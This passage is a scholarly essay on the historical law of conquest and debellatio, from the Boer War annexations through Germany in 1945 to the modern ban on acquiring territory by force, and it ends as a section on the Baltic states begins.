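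Britain's annexations of the two Boer republics appear to have been invalid when made, under Oppenheim's rule that conquest is not firm while war continues. Oppenheim nevertheless listed the republics alongside Hanover as examples of subjugation. He reconciled this with his rule by arguing that guerrilla war is not war in the legal sense, because once an army has broken up and its government has fallen, the remaining bands can harass the victor but no longer fight on behalf of a state. He conceded that the annexation of the Transvaal was premature, but thought it became valid when the British occupation became effective in 1901. He also acknowledged that many writers denied a conquest was firm while guerrillas were still fighting.

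Those writers had the better argument. The Boers had commanders, a political leadership and, by the end, some 20,000 men under arms, and "guerrillas" describes their tactics better than their legal position. Oppenheim's view also gave a state little legal reason to delay annexation. If it eventually won the war, it would face no legal consequences for having annexed too early, and in the meantime it could treat its opponents as rebels. Roberts threatened to do this in June 1900, when he gave Free Staters a fortnight to lay down their arms. In practice, Britain generally held captured burghers (citizens of the republics) as prisoners of war.

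The document that ended the fighting on 31 May 1902 is hard to reconcile with the British position. It describes the Boer signatories as acting as the governments of the two republics, and they agreed that their burghers would recognise Edward VII as their lawful sovereign. If Britain had extinguished both republics in 1900, they had no governments left to sign anything, and the burghers were already the king's subjects. Oppenheim accepted this consequence and treated the document as terms of surrender with no standing in international law. Sir Thomas Barclay, a British lawyer of the time, thought that Britain had recognised the Transvaal's government until the day of the surrender. Accounts therefore differ on whether the Transvaal ceased to exist in September 1900, at some point in 1901, or at the end of May 1902.

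#### What the courts did with the date

Courts mostly avoided deciding whether a state could annex territory while fighting continued. In *West Rand Central Gold Mining Company v. The King* (1905), a mining company wanted the British Crown to pay for gold that Transvaal officials had seized in October 1899, just before the war. The company argued that a conqueror inherits the debts of the state it conquers. The English court held instead that a conqueror may choose which obligations to take over. Quimbee's summary of the case gives 1 September 1900 as the end of the war, but that was the date of the annexation, and the Boers fought on for another 21 months. The company had no reason to dispute the date, since its claim depended on Britain having conquered the Transvaal.

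LawLibrary summarises a decision of the Orange River Colony's High Court from 17 November 1903 about property that a Boer officer had commandeered. The court applied the Boer republic's Commando Law of 1899 and held that an improper requisition by an unauthorised officer had not deprived the owner of title. It also held that annexation and surrender did not automatically make inhabitants British subjects, and that the law from before the annexation governed the rights of the belligerents. The British government's law officers had advised that burghers became British subjects on annexation. The court's approach was more sensible, because it let a British colonial court treat the Boers as a real belligerent without ruling that the Crown had annexed their country too soon.

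### Ethiopia, 1936 to 1941

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Emperor Haile Selassie left Addis Ababa on 2 May 1936, Italian troops entered the city on 5 May, and on 9 May Benito Mussolini proclaimed the annexation of the whole country. Italian troops had not yet reached large areas in the west and south. Ethiopian commanders kept armies in the field until early 1937, and guerrillas fought until Italian rule ended. The annexation was therefore premature under the old rule that a state could annex territory only after completing its conquest. It is also doubtful whether that rule still applied, since both countries belonged to the League of Nations and had joined the 1928 treaty renouncing war.

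In December 1936 Britain gave de facto recognition to Italian rule in Ethiopia, accepting that Italy controlled the area it governed. In November 1938 Britain gave de jure recognition, accepting the king of Italy as the lawful emperor of Ethiopia.

The difference between de facto and de jure recognition decided a lawsuit over Ethiopian state property. Haile Selassie, in exile in England, sued the telegraph company Cable and Wireless for money it owed the Ethiopian state under a contract from before the conquest. In July 1938 an English judge ruled for him, reasoning that a debt payable in England belonged to the lawful sovereign, and that Britain still recognised Haile Selassie as such even if Italy controlled Ethiopia in fact. The company appealed, and Britain granted Italy de jure recognition before the appeal court gave its decision. The court held in December that this recognition took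 effect from December 1936, before the emperor had begun his action, so the debt had passed to the king of Italy.

Britain's change of policy between the two judgments decided the result, and events in Ethiopia did not affect it. Neither court asked whether Italy had met the conditions for conquest, because English judges accept the government's statement about who is sovereign abroad. Oppenheim's claim that a conqueror's title needs no recognition may have been right as a rule between states, but a creditor's claim in London depended only on recognition.

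After Italy entered the Second World War against Britain in June 1940, Britain withdrew its recognition of Italian rule in Ethiopia. British and Ethiopian forces then drove the Italians out, and Haile Selassie re-entered his capital on 5 May 1941, exactly five years after the Italians captured it. In the peace treaty of 1947, Italy accepted responsibility towards Ethiopia for its acts from 3 October 1935, the day it invaded. Later writers have generally treated Ethiopia as the same state throughout.

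Ethiopia illustrates a problem with the idea that later success can validate an early annexation. In the spring of 1937, Italy's hold on Ethiopia looked at least as firm as Britain's hold on the Transvaal in the spring of 1901. The main armies were beaten, the capital was quiet, and the remaining resistance was in the countryside. Britain kept the Transvaal and Italy lost Ethiopia, but no lawyer could have predicted that from the facts at the time. If a conquest counts as firm only when nobody later reverses it, the condition is of little help to people who must decide during the conquest whose orders to obey.

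### Arguments for and against the rule

Defenders of conquest argued that it ended wars. Brunk and Hakimi (2024) reconstruct their reasoning in *The Prohibition of Annexations and The Foundations of Modern International Law*. If title follows control, everyone can see who has won, and the loser has less reason to keep fighting. Awarding title to the side with the better cause would give the side in the wrong less reason to agree to a peace treaty. Vattel added that without title "no certain possession can be obtained" of what an army takes, so the next generation could still fight over it.

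A second argument was that treating conquest as void would put nearly every border in doubt, since, as the American jurist Henry Wheaton observed, almost all the nations of Europe originally derived their title from conquest. This is a good reason to leave old conquests alone, but not to allow new ones. As Crawford explains, courts judge an old title by the law in force when it arose, so states could forbid conquest from a certain date and keep the borders they had. One famous arbitration, however, also required a title to satisfy later changes in the law. Critics object that this requirement would threaten many established titles.

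Oppenheim justified conquest by arguing that states which go to war know they are risking their existence. That argument works fairly well for two rivals that both wanted the war, but poorly for a small country that was invaded and did not choose that risk.

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it rewarded aggression. Brunk and Hakimi point out that it gave strong states an incentive to use force, because they would gain title if they succeeded. It also gave the winning side in a war a reason to keep fighting until the enemy was completely defeated, because after a partial victory it could gain title only if the loser signed a treaty ceding the territory.

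Conquest was also less final in practice than the argument suggests. Oppenheim wrote in 1912 that Prussia, Austria and Russia by then had good title to the Polish lands they had partitioned in the eighteenth century. He thought the partitions had been unlawful, but that other states had since accepted them. He noted that the Poles still hoped for a state, but he did not think this affected the title. Poland was independent again by the end of 1918. Germany took Alsace-Lorraine under a treaty signed in 1871, but lost the territory less than fifty years later. According to Brunk and Hakimi, the annexation had been controversial from the start, less because of the war than because the population was transferred without being consulted.

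Opposition to title by conquest was most organised in Latin America, where new states feared reconquest by Europe and later expansion by the United States. Brunk and Hakimi report that these states were committing themselves to respect one another's territory as early as 1810. In 1890 an inter-American conference in Washington resolved that conquest should no longer give title in the Americas. Oppenheim cited the resolution in a footnote and said that writers who rejected subjugation as a source of title showed "a lack of insight into the historical development of States and nations".

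### Peoples whom the law did not count as states

The conditions for conquest protected states. The *Eastern Greenland* judgment implies that only a state could lose territory by conquest. On that reading, conquest could not give title to the land of a people that European lawyers did not regard as a state. Colonial powers took title to such land by other means, usually with fewer conditions.

One way to claim title to land was to call it *terra nullius*, meaning that it belonged to no state. Crawford describes how governments used the term to justify colonising large inhabited areas. In 1975 the ICJ found that Western Sahara had not been *terra nullius* when Spain colonised it in the nineteenth century, because its people were politically organised under chiefs who could represent them.

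The other route was a treaty of cession with a local ruler. The reasoning here was rather strained, because a ruler without sovereignty had none to cede. Oppenheim's solution, which Brunk and Hakimi quote, was that a state outside the "Family of Nations" became a member of it "in some respects" by signing the treaty. This treated the state as sovereign for the purpose of ceding its territory and for very little else.

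The same assumption kept colonised peoples outside the law of occupation. Burra (2026) points out in *The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* that the Hague Regulations mention no colonial exception. Their drafters did not need one, since the rules protected only territory that had a recognised sovereign. An army that took an African or Asian territory could therefore govern it as a possession immediately.

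*Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), a United States Supreme Court decision, shows how little a court might ask about a conquest of this kind. Land speculators had bought large tracts in what are now Illinois and Indiana from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. William M'Intosh held a later grant from the United States government. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh, holding that European discovery had given Britain, and then the United States, the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants, who could live on it but could not pass title to private buyers.

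Marshall relied on conquest as well as discovery. "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. He admitted that treating the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest might seem "extravagant," but thought a court had to accept the claim once a nation had been built on it. He did not identify a war in which anyone had defeated the Piankeshaw, or a date when their resistance ended. Four years earlier, the same Court had treated Britain's occupation of Castine as merely suspending American sovereignty.

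Burma provides the clearest contrast with the Boers. British and Indian troops took Mandalay, the capital of the Burmese kingdom, in November 1885, after a campaign of about two weeks, and sent King Thibaw into exile. Britain proclaimed the annexation of his territories on 1 January 1886. Resistance then spread across the country. Britain needed more than 30,000 soldiers and armed police to suppress it, and the fighting lasted until about 1890.

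Britain's conquest of Burma followed almost the same sequence as its conquest of the Transvaal. In both wars it took the capital, announced the annexation and then fought guerrillas for much longer than it had taken to defeat the main army. Burma was also plainly a state, with a king, ministers and treaties with Britain, France and Italy. Yet British officials called the Burmese fighters "dacoits", or bandits, and executed many of them, while the Boers became prisoners of war and their leaders negotiated the terms of surrender. Oppenheim discussed in several footnotes exactly when Britain's title to the Transvaal became good. He did not give Burma the same attention, and it is hard to find a legal difference between the two wars that would explain why.

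The exclusion outlasted the rule that conquest could give title. According to Burra, a 1948 draft of Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, expressly included "colonial conflicts". The wording would have protected people in these conflicts, but only by treating the conflicts as internal matters of the colonial power. Some Western states objected even to that, and the final text of 1949 does not mention colonies. India and other newly independent states still read the article as covering anti-colonial wars. In 1977 the First Additional Protocol reclassified wars against colonial domination as international.

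## Debellatio, the extinction of a defeated state

While conquest gave the victor land, debellatio (from the Latin for "warring down") was the older law's term for a defeat so complete that the losing state itself ceased to exist. In his treatise on occupation, Eyal Benvenisti defines it by three conditions: the state has been totally defeated, its national institutions have disintegrated, and none of its allies is still fighting the victor on its behalf.

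Lawyers have never agreed on how debellatio relates to subjugation. Heintschel von Heinegg (2004), in *Factors in War to Peace Transitions*, quotes a definition from a later edition of Oppenheim's treatise under which the victor exterminates the enemy state by annexing its territory. Benvenisti's definition is more useful because it leaves out annexation. A victor can destroy a government without annexing its territory, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945.

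Dinstein's conditions, which Peter Konchak, a US Army lawyer, summarises in the Lieber Institute's *The “Total Defeat” of Hamas and the End of NIAC* (2024), are a little more detailed. The victor must occupy all of the loser's territory, and the loser's armed forces must be beaten and its government must have collapsed. No other state may still be fighting on the loser's side, and no government in exile may be offering "effective opposition".

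Carthage is the standard example of debellatio. In 149 BC the city submitted unconditionally to Rome and handed over 300 hostages and its weapons, but it was still a state. When the Roman consuls then ordered its people to abandon the city and settle inland, the Carthaginians refused, rearmed and held out for three years. Scipio Aemilianus destroyed Carthage's field army and then took the city in the spring of 146 BC. The Romans killed or enslaved the inhabitants, demolished the city and turned its territory into a province.

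No Carthaginian government survived anywhere, and no ally was fighting to restore one. Carthage is a poor guide to modern cases, though, because the Romans destroyed the community along with its institutions. In the cases lawyers argue about today, the government is gone but millions of its former citizens still live in the country.

### What falls short of debellatio

The losing side can surrender only if it still has an institution able to do so. The Lieber Institute's *Defeat* treats unconditional surrender and debellatio as separate ways a war between states can end. Japan's government surrendered in September 1945 and continued under American supervision, and Japan remained a state throughout.

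Occupying a whole country does not amount to debellatio if its allies or exiled forces keep fighting, as Dinstein explains in *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation*.

A state also survives when a foreign army replaces its rulers. Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Kampala in April 1979, and a new government of the same Ugandan state took office within days.

A state can also lose its government without being defeated by a foreign power. Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991 and had no effective replacement for years, but other states continued to treat Somalia as a state. This counts against any theory that a state cannot exist without a government, including the best-known theory about Germany.

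### Germany in May and June 1945

The German High Command signed an unconditional surrender at Reims on 7 May 1945, and its representatives signed again in Berlin the next day. The document covered the armed forces, and no civilian government signed it. A cabinet of sorts remained at Flensburg, near the Danish border, under Admiral Karl Dönitz, whom Hitler had named as his successor as head of state. British troops arrested Dönitz and his ministers on 23 May.

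On 5 June 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France issued the *Declaration regarding the defeat of Germany and the assumption of supreme authority*, usually called the Berlin Declaration. It stated that Germany had no central government capable of keeping order or carrying out the victors' demands. In the main clauses, reproduced in Vali's *Legal-Constitutional Doctrines on Germany's Post-World War II Status* (1965), the four governments assumed "supreme authority with respect to Germany", including all the powers of the German government, the High Command and every state and municipal authority. They added that this "does not effect the annexation of Germany", and reserved the right to settle its borders and status later.

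In practice each of the four commanders governed one zone, and together they formed a Control Council for matters affecting the whole country.

This arrangement matched neither of the familiar models. It was not subjugation in Oppenheim's sense, because Germany had not been annexed. But Germany also had no ousted government waiting to return, as Norway and the Netherlands had during their occupations. The English lawyer R. Y. Jennings, later a judge of the ICJ, admitted in 1946 that the Declaration hardly fitted "orthodox legal categories".

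### Kelsen's argument

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had emigrated to the United States, thought that the answer was simple and that Germany no longer existed. His argument has six steps:

1. A state exists in international law only while it has an independent government of its own.
2. Germany's government ended with the surrender, or at the latest when the Allies removed Dönitz, and they put no German government in its place.
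3. Germany had therefore ceased to be a state.
4. War can exist only between states, so the war was over as well.
5. Belligerent occupation requires a continuing war and an enemy state whose government might get its territory back. Germany met neither requirement, so the Hague Regulations did not apply.
6. The four powers now held supreme authority over the land and its people, which meant that they held sovereignty over it jointly.

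Lawyers call joint sovereignty of this kind a condominium. In *Is a Peace Treaty with Germany Legally Possible and Politically Desirable?*, Kelsen (1947) applied the same reasoning to the peace settlement. If Germany had ceased to exist, it could not sign a treaty, and any later German state would be a new one.

### The replies to each step

The first step is the most doubtful. It treats a government as essential to a state, whereas international law generally allows a state to survive a period without one. Kelsen's case was stronger in 1945 than it would be now, since most of the occupied states of Europe had kept governments in exile and Somalia's collapse was decades away. But his contemporaries had an alternative. According to Meister's (1950) survey of foreign opinion on Germany's status, *Stimmen des Auslandes zur Rechtslage Deutschlands*, the 1948 edition of Oppenheim's treatise described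 Germany's international personality as "suspended" until a free German government could again make treaties.

West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court adopted a similar position in 1973. Bavaria had challenged a treaty in which West Germany agreed to normal relations with East Germany, arguing that it abandoned reunification. The Court upheld the treaty and held that the German Reich, the state founded in the nineteenth century, had survived both the surrender and the Allied takeover. The Reich still had legal capacity but could not act, because it had no organs of its own. The Court considered the Federal Republic the same state as the Reich, though it covered only part of the territory.

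In practice, continuity determined who owed the old debts and who was a citizen. This answers a question Kelsen might have asked, which is how a state that could do nothing for decades differed from no state at all. In 1953 the Federal Republic accepted liability for the Reich's pre-war foreign debts, and it recognised a single German citizenship that included people in the East. But the Court was hardly neutral, because, as Vali explains, the Federal Republic's constitution rested on the idea that Germany still existed. He describes that idea as a useful legal fiction.

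East Germany's position also followed its interests. In 1949 it presented itself as the core of a continuing Germany. In 1950 it officially held that two entirely new states had emerged, and after 1955 it claimed that both states were successors to the old one. Vali notes that a complete break would have undermined the Soviet demand for a peace treaty and barred East Germany from claiming the Reich's assets abroad.

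Kelsen's second step was correct that Germany had no central government, but it ignored the reason. Algot Bagge, a Swedish supreme court judge whose article Meister summarises, pointed out that the Allies could have appointed a German government or let the population elect one. They had political reasons for doing neither. Bagge argued that a victor cannot gain rights over a country by preventing it from forming a government. This seems right, because otherwise an occupier could escape its duties by arresting the country's ministers.

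The fourth step failed in an English court in *R v. Bottrill* (1946). Kuechenmeister, a German internee, sought his release, arguing that Germany had ceased to exist, so the war was over and he was no longer an enemy alien. The Foreign Secretary certified that Germany still existed as a state and that Britain remained at war with it. The court treated the certificate as conclusive and ruled against Kuechenmeister, who also lost his appeal. *The Legal Status of Germany* (1946), a note on the case, cites both Kelsen's argument and a 1924 House of Lords decision that had accepted the government's word on whether a foreign ruler was sovereign.

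The judges in *Bottrill* did not examine Kelsen's reasoning, so the case is good evidence of what the British government thought but weak evidence on whether Kelsen was right. But other governments and courts took the same view of the war. The United States Court of Claims reasoned in 1948 that the war could not be over while American troops still occupied the enemy countries. It is hard to maintain that Germany had ceased to exist if the victors themselves insisted that they were still at war with it. The position did have some absurd consequences. According to a newspaper report that Meister cites, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, accepted in 1950 that the Allies were legally at war even with their own High Commissioners, since these officials exercised German sovereignty.

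The conclusion that the Allies had become sovereign conflicts with their disclaimer of annexation. Vali adds that the Allies continued to call their presence an occupation, and "one does not 'occupy' one's own territory". A state can temporarily exercise another's sovereign powers without acquiring them.

#### Jennings's middle position

Jennings argued that because the Allies could lawfully have annexed all of Germany, they could lawfully take the less drastic step of taking over its government. On this view, the German state survived, but the Allies were not ordinary occupiers. Earlier writers, he argued, had assumed that total victory would lead to either a peace treaty or annexation, whereas in Germany the Allies ruled directly between final victory and the formal end of the war.

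The argument derives a lesser right from the Allies' right to annex Germany, so it fails if they had no right to annex. Few lawyers would have questioned such a right in 1912, but by 1945 it was open to serious doubt because Germany and all four Allies had joined the 1928 treaty renouncing war.

Other writers reached Jennings's conclusion by calling the Allies trustees for the German people, on the model of American rule in Cuba after the war with Spain in 1898. Franz Peter, a Swiss critic, replied that a trustee acts for the benefit of the people in its care, while the Allies were in Germany mainly to protect themselves from another war. He thought a real trustee should have fewer powers than a military occupier.

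### What depended on the answer

The dispute affected what the victors could lawfully do in Germany. Article 43 would have required them, as occupiers, to keep German law and institutions largely intact, but they intended to change both extensively. The Control Council repealed Nazi laws and in February 1947 abolished the state of Prussia. The Allies also dismantled factories as reparations, and the authorities in the Soviet zone broke up large estates without compensation.

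Kelsen argued that either Germany had ceased to exist, or the Hague Regulations applied and "many measures taken by the occupant Powers" had violated them, so that a future German government might hold the Allies responsible. He offered the Allies a complete legal defence, but to use it they had to accept that they had ended the German state, which they did not want to say.

Allied officials tried to avoid the choice. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the British attorney general, told the appeal judges in *Bottrill* that Britain was "in belligerent occupation of Germany". But the British general Sir Brian Robertson told the mayor of Essen that the Hague Convention had never envisaged such a situation. He said the commanders' powers had no limits "save those which they choose to adopt". Each statement suited its immediate purpose, but the two are very difficult to reconcile.

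An American tribunal at Nuremberg gave the most careful defence of the Allied position in its December 1947 judgment on a group of Nazi judges and legal officials. It held that the rules of occupation apply while an army is still in the field trying to restore the country "to its true owner", but not once the fighting is over, no such army remains and the enemy has been subjugated. It also said that the Allies had a wider humanitarian duty to rebuild German government, industry and food supply because these had broken down.

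This reasoning uses the conditions for debellatio without relying on the extinction of the state. It also matches the reason the main Nuremberg tribunal gave for rejecting Germany's own annexations, which was that Allied armies were still in the field. The same rule therefore denied Germany the benefits of conquest and released the Allies from the duties of occupation. The rule is consistent, although both results suited those applying it.

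In September 1946, Max Huber wrote to the American secretary of state on behalf of the ICRC, objecting that a country's unconditional surrender did not deprive its nationals of protection under the Hague and Geneva conventions. Bagge observed that lawyers had always applied the Hague rules during armistices, when the fighting had stopped but the war had not legally ended. A few articles make sense only if the enemy has an army, but he saw no reason for the others to lapse too.

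Huber and Bagge had the better argument, because residents need more protection when they have no army or government to bargain for them. The Allies could also have justified much of what they did under Article 43 itself, since no occupier could be expected to enforce the Nuremberg race laws. Abolishing Prussia would have been much harder to justify that way. The legal division of the American military government came close to Huber and Bagge's view in March 1947, when it advised that the Hague section on occupation did not literally apply but that many of its provisions expressed general principles binding any victor.

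### Whether the doctrine survives

Benvenisti thinks that debellatio has no place in modern law. The doctrine assumed that sovereignty belonged to a government, so the victor could acquire it when the government fell. If sovereignty belongs to the people of the territory, as the principle of self-determination implies, they keep it when their government falls, and the victor is an occupier however complete its victory.

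The Geneva Conventions of 1949 support this conclusion, because they apply to "all cases of partial or total occupation" and make no exception for a completely defeated state. The ban on acquiring territory by force also removes the premise that Jennings's argument depended on.

Heintschel von Heinegg still uses the term debellatio, but only to describe a factual situation in which one side has lost so totally that the other alone can decide the fate of its territory and authorities. Debellatio no longer gives the victor title to territory, and lawyers must presume that the defeated state continues. Total defeat may still end the war, although he rejects the old argument that it does so automatically by annihilating the defeated state.

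Konchak's article for the Lieber Institute gives the doctrine more force. Citing Dinstein, he writes that after debellatio the victor may carry out a "transformative occupation", restructuring the country's institutions without the consent of its former sovereign. His position revives the practical question from 1945 without claiming that the victor acquires title. It is hard to reconcile with a presumption that the state continues, since a state that still exists presumably has an interest in keeping its constitution.

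#### Iraq in 2003

In *Who's Got the Title?*, Patterson (2006) argues that the invasion of Iraq "silently effected debellatio" when Saddam Hussein's government ceased to function. She contends that occupation law, which is meant to preserve a country's institutions, was poorly suited to a coalition that wanted to rebuild the Iraqi state. Her modern version of debellatio would give the victor temporary and conditional title, limited by human rights and the people's right to self-determination. Political scientist Victor Le Vine also compared Iraq to post-war Germany in *U.S. rules Iraq under international law doctrine of ‘debellatio’*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

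The comparison is quite good on Benvenisti's factual conditions, because the Iraqi army had dissolved, the central government had gone and no ally was fighting for it. Patterson is also right that the occupiers did more than the Hague Regulations normally allow. The Coalition Provisional Authority disbanded the army and opened most of the economy to foreign ownership.

Her legal conclusion is weaker. Resolution 1483, which recognised the occupation, also reaffirmed Iraq's sovereignty. *The Occupation of Iraq*, by Benvenisti and Guy Keinan, likewise analyses the episode as an occupation. In 2004 Iraq's government creditors negotiated a reduction of debts that Saddam's government had run up, which suggests that the debtor state still existed. And if an occupier exceeds its powers, lawyers usually conclude that it has broken the law, not that it must have had title.

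Part of the confusion came from the word "sovereign". The American Society of International Law commentary *Security Council Resolution 1483 on the Rebuilding of Iraq* distinguishes a population's ability to govern itself from a state's capacity to hold international rights and duties. Iraqis had lost the ability to govern themselves in 2003, but Iraq kept its legal capacity as a state. Patterson's temporary title would blur that distinction and give an invader a reason to destroy more of the enemy's government than necessary.

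#### Afghanistan in 2021

Some writers have also described the fall of the Afghan republic as debellatio. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021 and President Ashraf Ghani fled. The army had disintegrated, and the last American troops left on 30 August without fighting to save the government. The remaining opponents in the Panjshir valley lost their main positions in early September.

Those events resemble the three conditions, but debellatio concerns the defeat of one state by another, and the victor here was an Afghan movement. The Taliban took over the ministries of an existing state and ordered its civil servants back to work, so Afghanistan had a new government, whether or not other states recognised it.

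A closer parallel is the law of civil war, under which the total defeat of one side can end the armed conflict. Konchak discusses the usual case, in which a state defeats an armed group. He proposes reversing the ICTY's test for whether such a group is organised enough to be a party to a war, and asking whether it has lost its command structure, its supplies and its ability to mount joint operations. Ghani's army had lost nearly all of these by September 2021. On this reasoning, the defeat eliminated a party to the war but did not affect whether Afghanistan continued as a state.

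### The condition outside the victor's reach

Two of Benvenisti's conditions concern the fate of the defeated state's forces and institutions, and the third depends on other states, which may be fighting thousands of kilometres away.

Poland survived as a state under total occupation because the third condition was not met. Germany invaded on 1 September 1939 and the Soviet Union on 17 September. The Soviet government declared that day that the Polish state had ceased to exist, although Warsaw held out for about ten more days. By early October the two invaders controlled the whole country and had shut down its national institutions. But a Polish government had formed in Paris, Polish units were assembling in France, and Britain and France were at war with Germany.

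In June 1940 France fell and the Polish government moved to London. If Britain had then made peace with Germany, Poland would probably have lost both its last fighting ally and its government's base. Under the old doctrine, that decision by the British cabinet might have ended the Polish state that summer without any change in Poland itself.

A victor can hold every town and still not have completed a debellatio if the defeated state's allies are still fighting. This rule protected small states with powerful allies, but not isolated ones. No ally fought for Ethiopia between 1936 and 1940, for instance, so its claim to have survived as a state under the old law rested largely on its own guerrillas.

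It is also unclear how much an ally must do. Under Benvenisti's wording, the ally must be fighting on the defeated state's behalf, which is why Japan did not prevent a debellatio of Germany. Japan was still at war with the United States and Britain in May 1945, but no Japanese force was trying to restore a German government. Motives are often more mixed. Britain, for example, was also fighting for itself in 1940. Dinstein's requirement that an exiled government offer effective opposition excludes a cabinet that only issues statements, but it does not specify how many soldiers or ships would be enough.

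## The ban on acquiring territory by force

In 1912 Oppenheim treated title by conquest as settled law. By 1970 states had rejected it, even for a victor that had fought in self-defence. They did so in stages rather than through a single treaty, first restricting war, then refusing to recognise some of its results, and only later agreeing on a rule about title. Lawyers therefore still disagree about when conquest stopped giving title.

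### From the League Covenant to Manchuria

The Covenant of the League of Nations, in force from 1920, obliged members to respect one another's "territorial integrity" against external aggression. It did not ban war, but members had to try arbitration or the League's Council first and then wait three months, after which some wars were lawful. It was therefore unclear who owned land won in a lawful war. Brunk and Hakimi report that some lawyers read the Covenant as ruling out every annexation by war. Others made an exception for self-defence, and a third group would have let a state keep what it won in any war the Covenant allowed.

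In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". The Pact restricted war more than the Covenant had, but it did less about territory. The negotiators dropped a ban on annexation that was in an early draft, and the final text does not mention territory. One could still infer that a state which broke the Pact should gain nothing by it.

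After Japan seized Manchuria, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson told Japan and China in January 1932 that his government would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in breach of the Kellogg-Briand Pact. In March the Assembly of the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty to withhold recognition too. Lawyers came to call Stimson's policy the Stimson Doctrine, but the idea was older. The United States had sent Japan a similar warning about China in 1915, and Latin American governments had been drafting non-recognition clauses since the nineteenth century. In the Montevideo Convention of 1933, American states accepted a "precise obligation" not to recognise territorial gains made by force.

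The doctrine denied Japan a recognised title to Manchuria but did not weaken its control, which lasted until the Soviet army invaded in August 1945. The doctrine also applied only to gains from unlawful force.

### Nuremberg and the UN Charter

At the main Nuremberg trial, defence lawyers argued that the rules of occupation no longer bound Germany in several countries because it had completely subjugated and absorbed them. The judges expressly left open whether aggression can ever give title. They relied instead on the older law of conquest, which allowed a state to acquire territory only once the fighting was over. On that ground, Germany had not acquired any of the territory it occupied after 1 September 1939. The judgment is often cited against conquest, but this part of it applied a rule from when conquest was still lawful.

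Article 2(4) of the UN Charter (1945) forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. Like the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the article regulates force and does not mention title to territory. The ban on force made it fairly easy to conclude that an aggressor could no longer acquire territory. But a state that fought back lawfully against an attack and ended the war holding some of the attacker's territory had broken no rule on force.

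Several prominent lawyers thought a state that took land while defending itself against aggression could keep it. According to Brunk and Hakimi, they argued that aggressors deserved punishment and that the victim might need the territory for its future safety. They also pointed to the land the Allies had reallocated after the Second World War. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, treated any forcible annexation as an offence in its 1951 draft code, but its 1954 version covered only annexation "by means of acts contrary to international law".

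In October 1970, the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration by consensus. Under the Declaration, no state may acquire another's territory by the threat or use of force, or recognise such an acquisition as legal, and there is no exception for a lawful war. Newly independent states had pressed for this because the great powers had a large say in whether a given use of force counted as lawful, at least through their Security Council vetoes. A weak state was safer under a rule that did not depend on that judgment. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states by itself, but the ICJ has repeatedly cited this one as evidence of customary law.

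### The cut-off date

In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro date the turning point to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. Other writers date it to the UN Charter. Brunk and Hakimi argue that the absolute ban took shape only during decolonisation and was complete in 1970.

Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates wars of aggression from lawful wars. An aggressor could gain no title after 1945, and probably none after 1928 if it had joined the Pact. For a state that fought lawfully, the question remained open until about 1970. The distinction does not help Israel in the Golan Heights, which it captured from Syria in 1967 in what it considers a war of self-defence. The old doctrine required annexation as well as possession, and Israel did not extend its law to the Golan until December 1981, after even the latest of the proposed dates.

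States that conquered land before the ban took effect kept their titles, because courts judge a title by the law in force when it arose. The 1970 Declaration also preserves valid agreements made before the Charter. Mexico therefore cannot use the modern rule to reclaim California, which it ceded in 1848 while American troops occupied its capital.

The drawback of this approach is that it protects whoever had conquered most by the deadline. In Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, the historian Nicholas Mulder criticises the Pact on this ground, calling it a conservative move by powers whose empires were already at their peak. His criticism has merit, but decolonisation separately addressed part of the problem. From 1960 the General Assembly treated colonial peoples as entitled to independence, whatever title the colonial power held.

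### Article 47 and the residents of annexed land

A void annexation can still do great harm if the occupier's courts enforce it. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention therefore keeps the residents' protections in force even if the occupier annexes all or part of the territory.

Some drafters worried that mentioning annexation in the treaty might seem to accept it. According to the ICRC's 1958 commentary, government experts had proposed writing "alleged annexation", and some delegates wanted to remove the reference. The conference kept it, reasoning that an explicit mention would better protect residents.

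Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention affects, for example, whether Russia may conscript men in Crimea. The Convention forbids an occupier to compel protected persons to serve in its forces. Russia has drafted men in Crimea since 2015 on the basis that they are Russian citizens living in Russia. If the annexation had changed the status of the land, this would be ordinary military service. Under Article 47, it remains a breach of the law of occupation for as long as the occupation continues.

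### What non-recognition requires

Other states also have a duty not to treat the annexed land as lawfully acquired. In the negotiations for the 1970 Declaration, many non-aligned states wanted a wider duty. The Syrian delegate objected to the words "as legal", fearing that they would let governments accept an aggressor's control in practice while denying its title. Western states insisted on the narrower wording. A government may therefore acknowledge that Russia controls Crimea, and negotiate with Moscow about prisoners held there, without breaching this duty.

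The ICJ set out some of the practical consequences in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's unlawful presence in Namibia. States had to avoid treaties and dealings that implied South Africa had authority there. But they should still accept the registration of births, deaths and marriages, since ignoring those records would hurt only the inhabitants. Similarly, the European Union has banned imports from Crimea since June 2014 unless they carry Ukrainian certificates of origin.

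The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility attach the duty of non-recognition to serious breaches of peremptory norms, which are rules that no treaty can override. The Commission's later list of such norms includes the ban on aggression and the right to self-determination, but does not list the ban on annexation separately. Brunk and Hakimi see this as a technical weakness that obscures the rule the duty was created to protect. The omission probably matters little in practice, because almost any forcible annexation today would also violate one of those two norms.

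### Five tests of the rule

#### The Baltic states, 1940 to 1991

In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and then moved in troops, who met no significant resistance. The three countries held elections in July with a single list of candidates in each. The new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which had annexed all three countries by 6 August. Germany held them from 1941 until the Soviet army returned in 1944.

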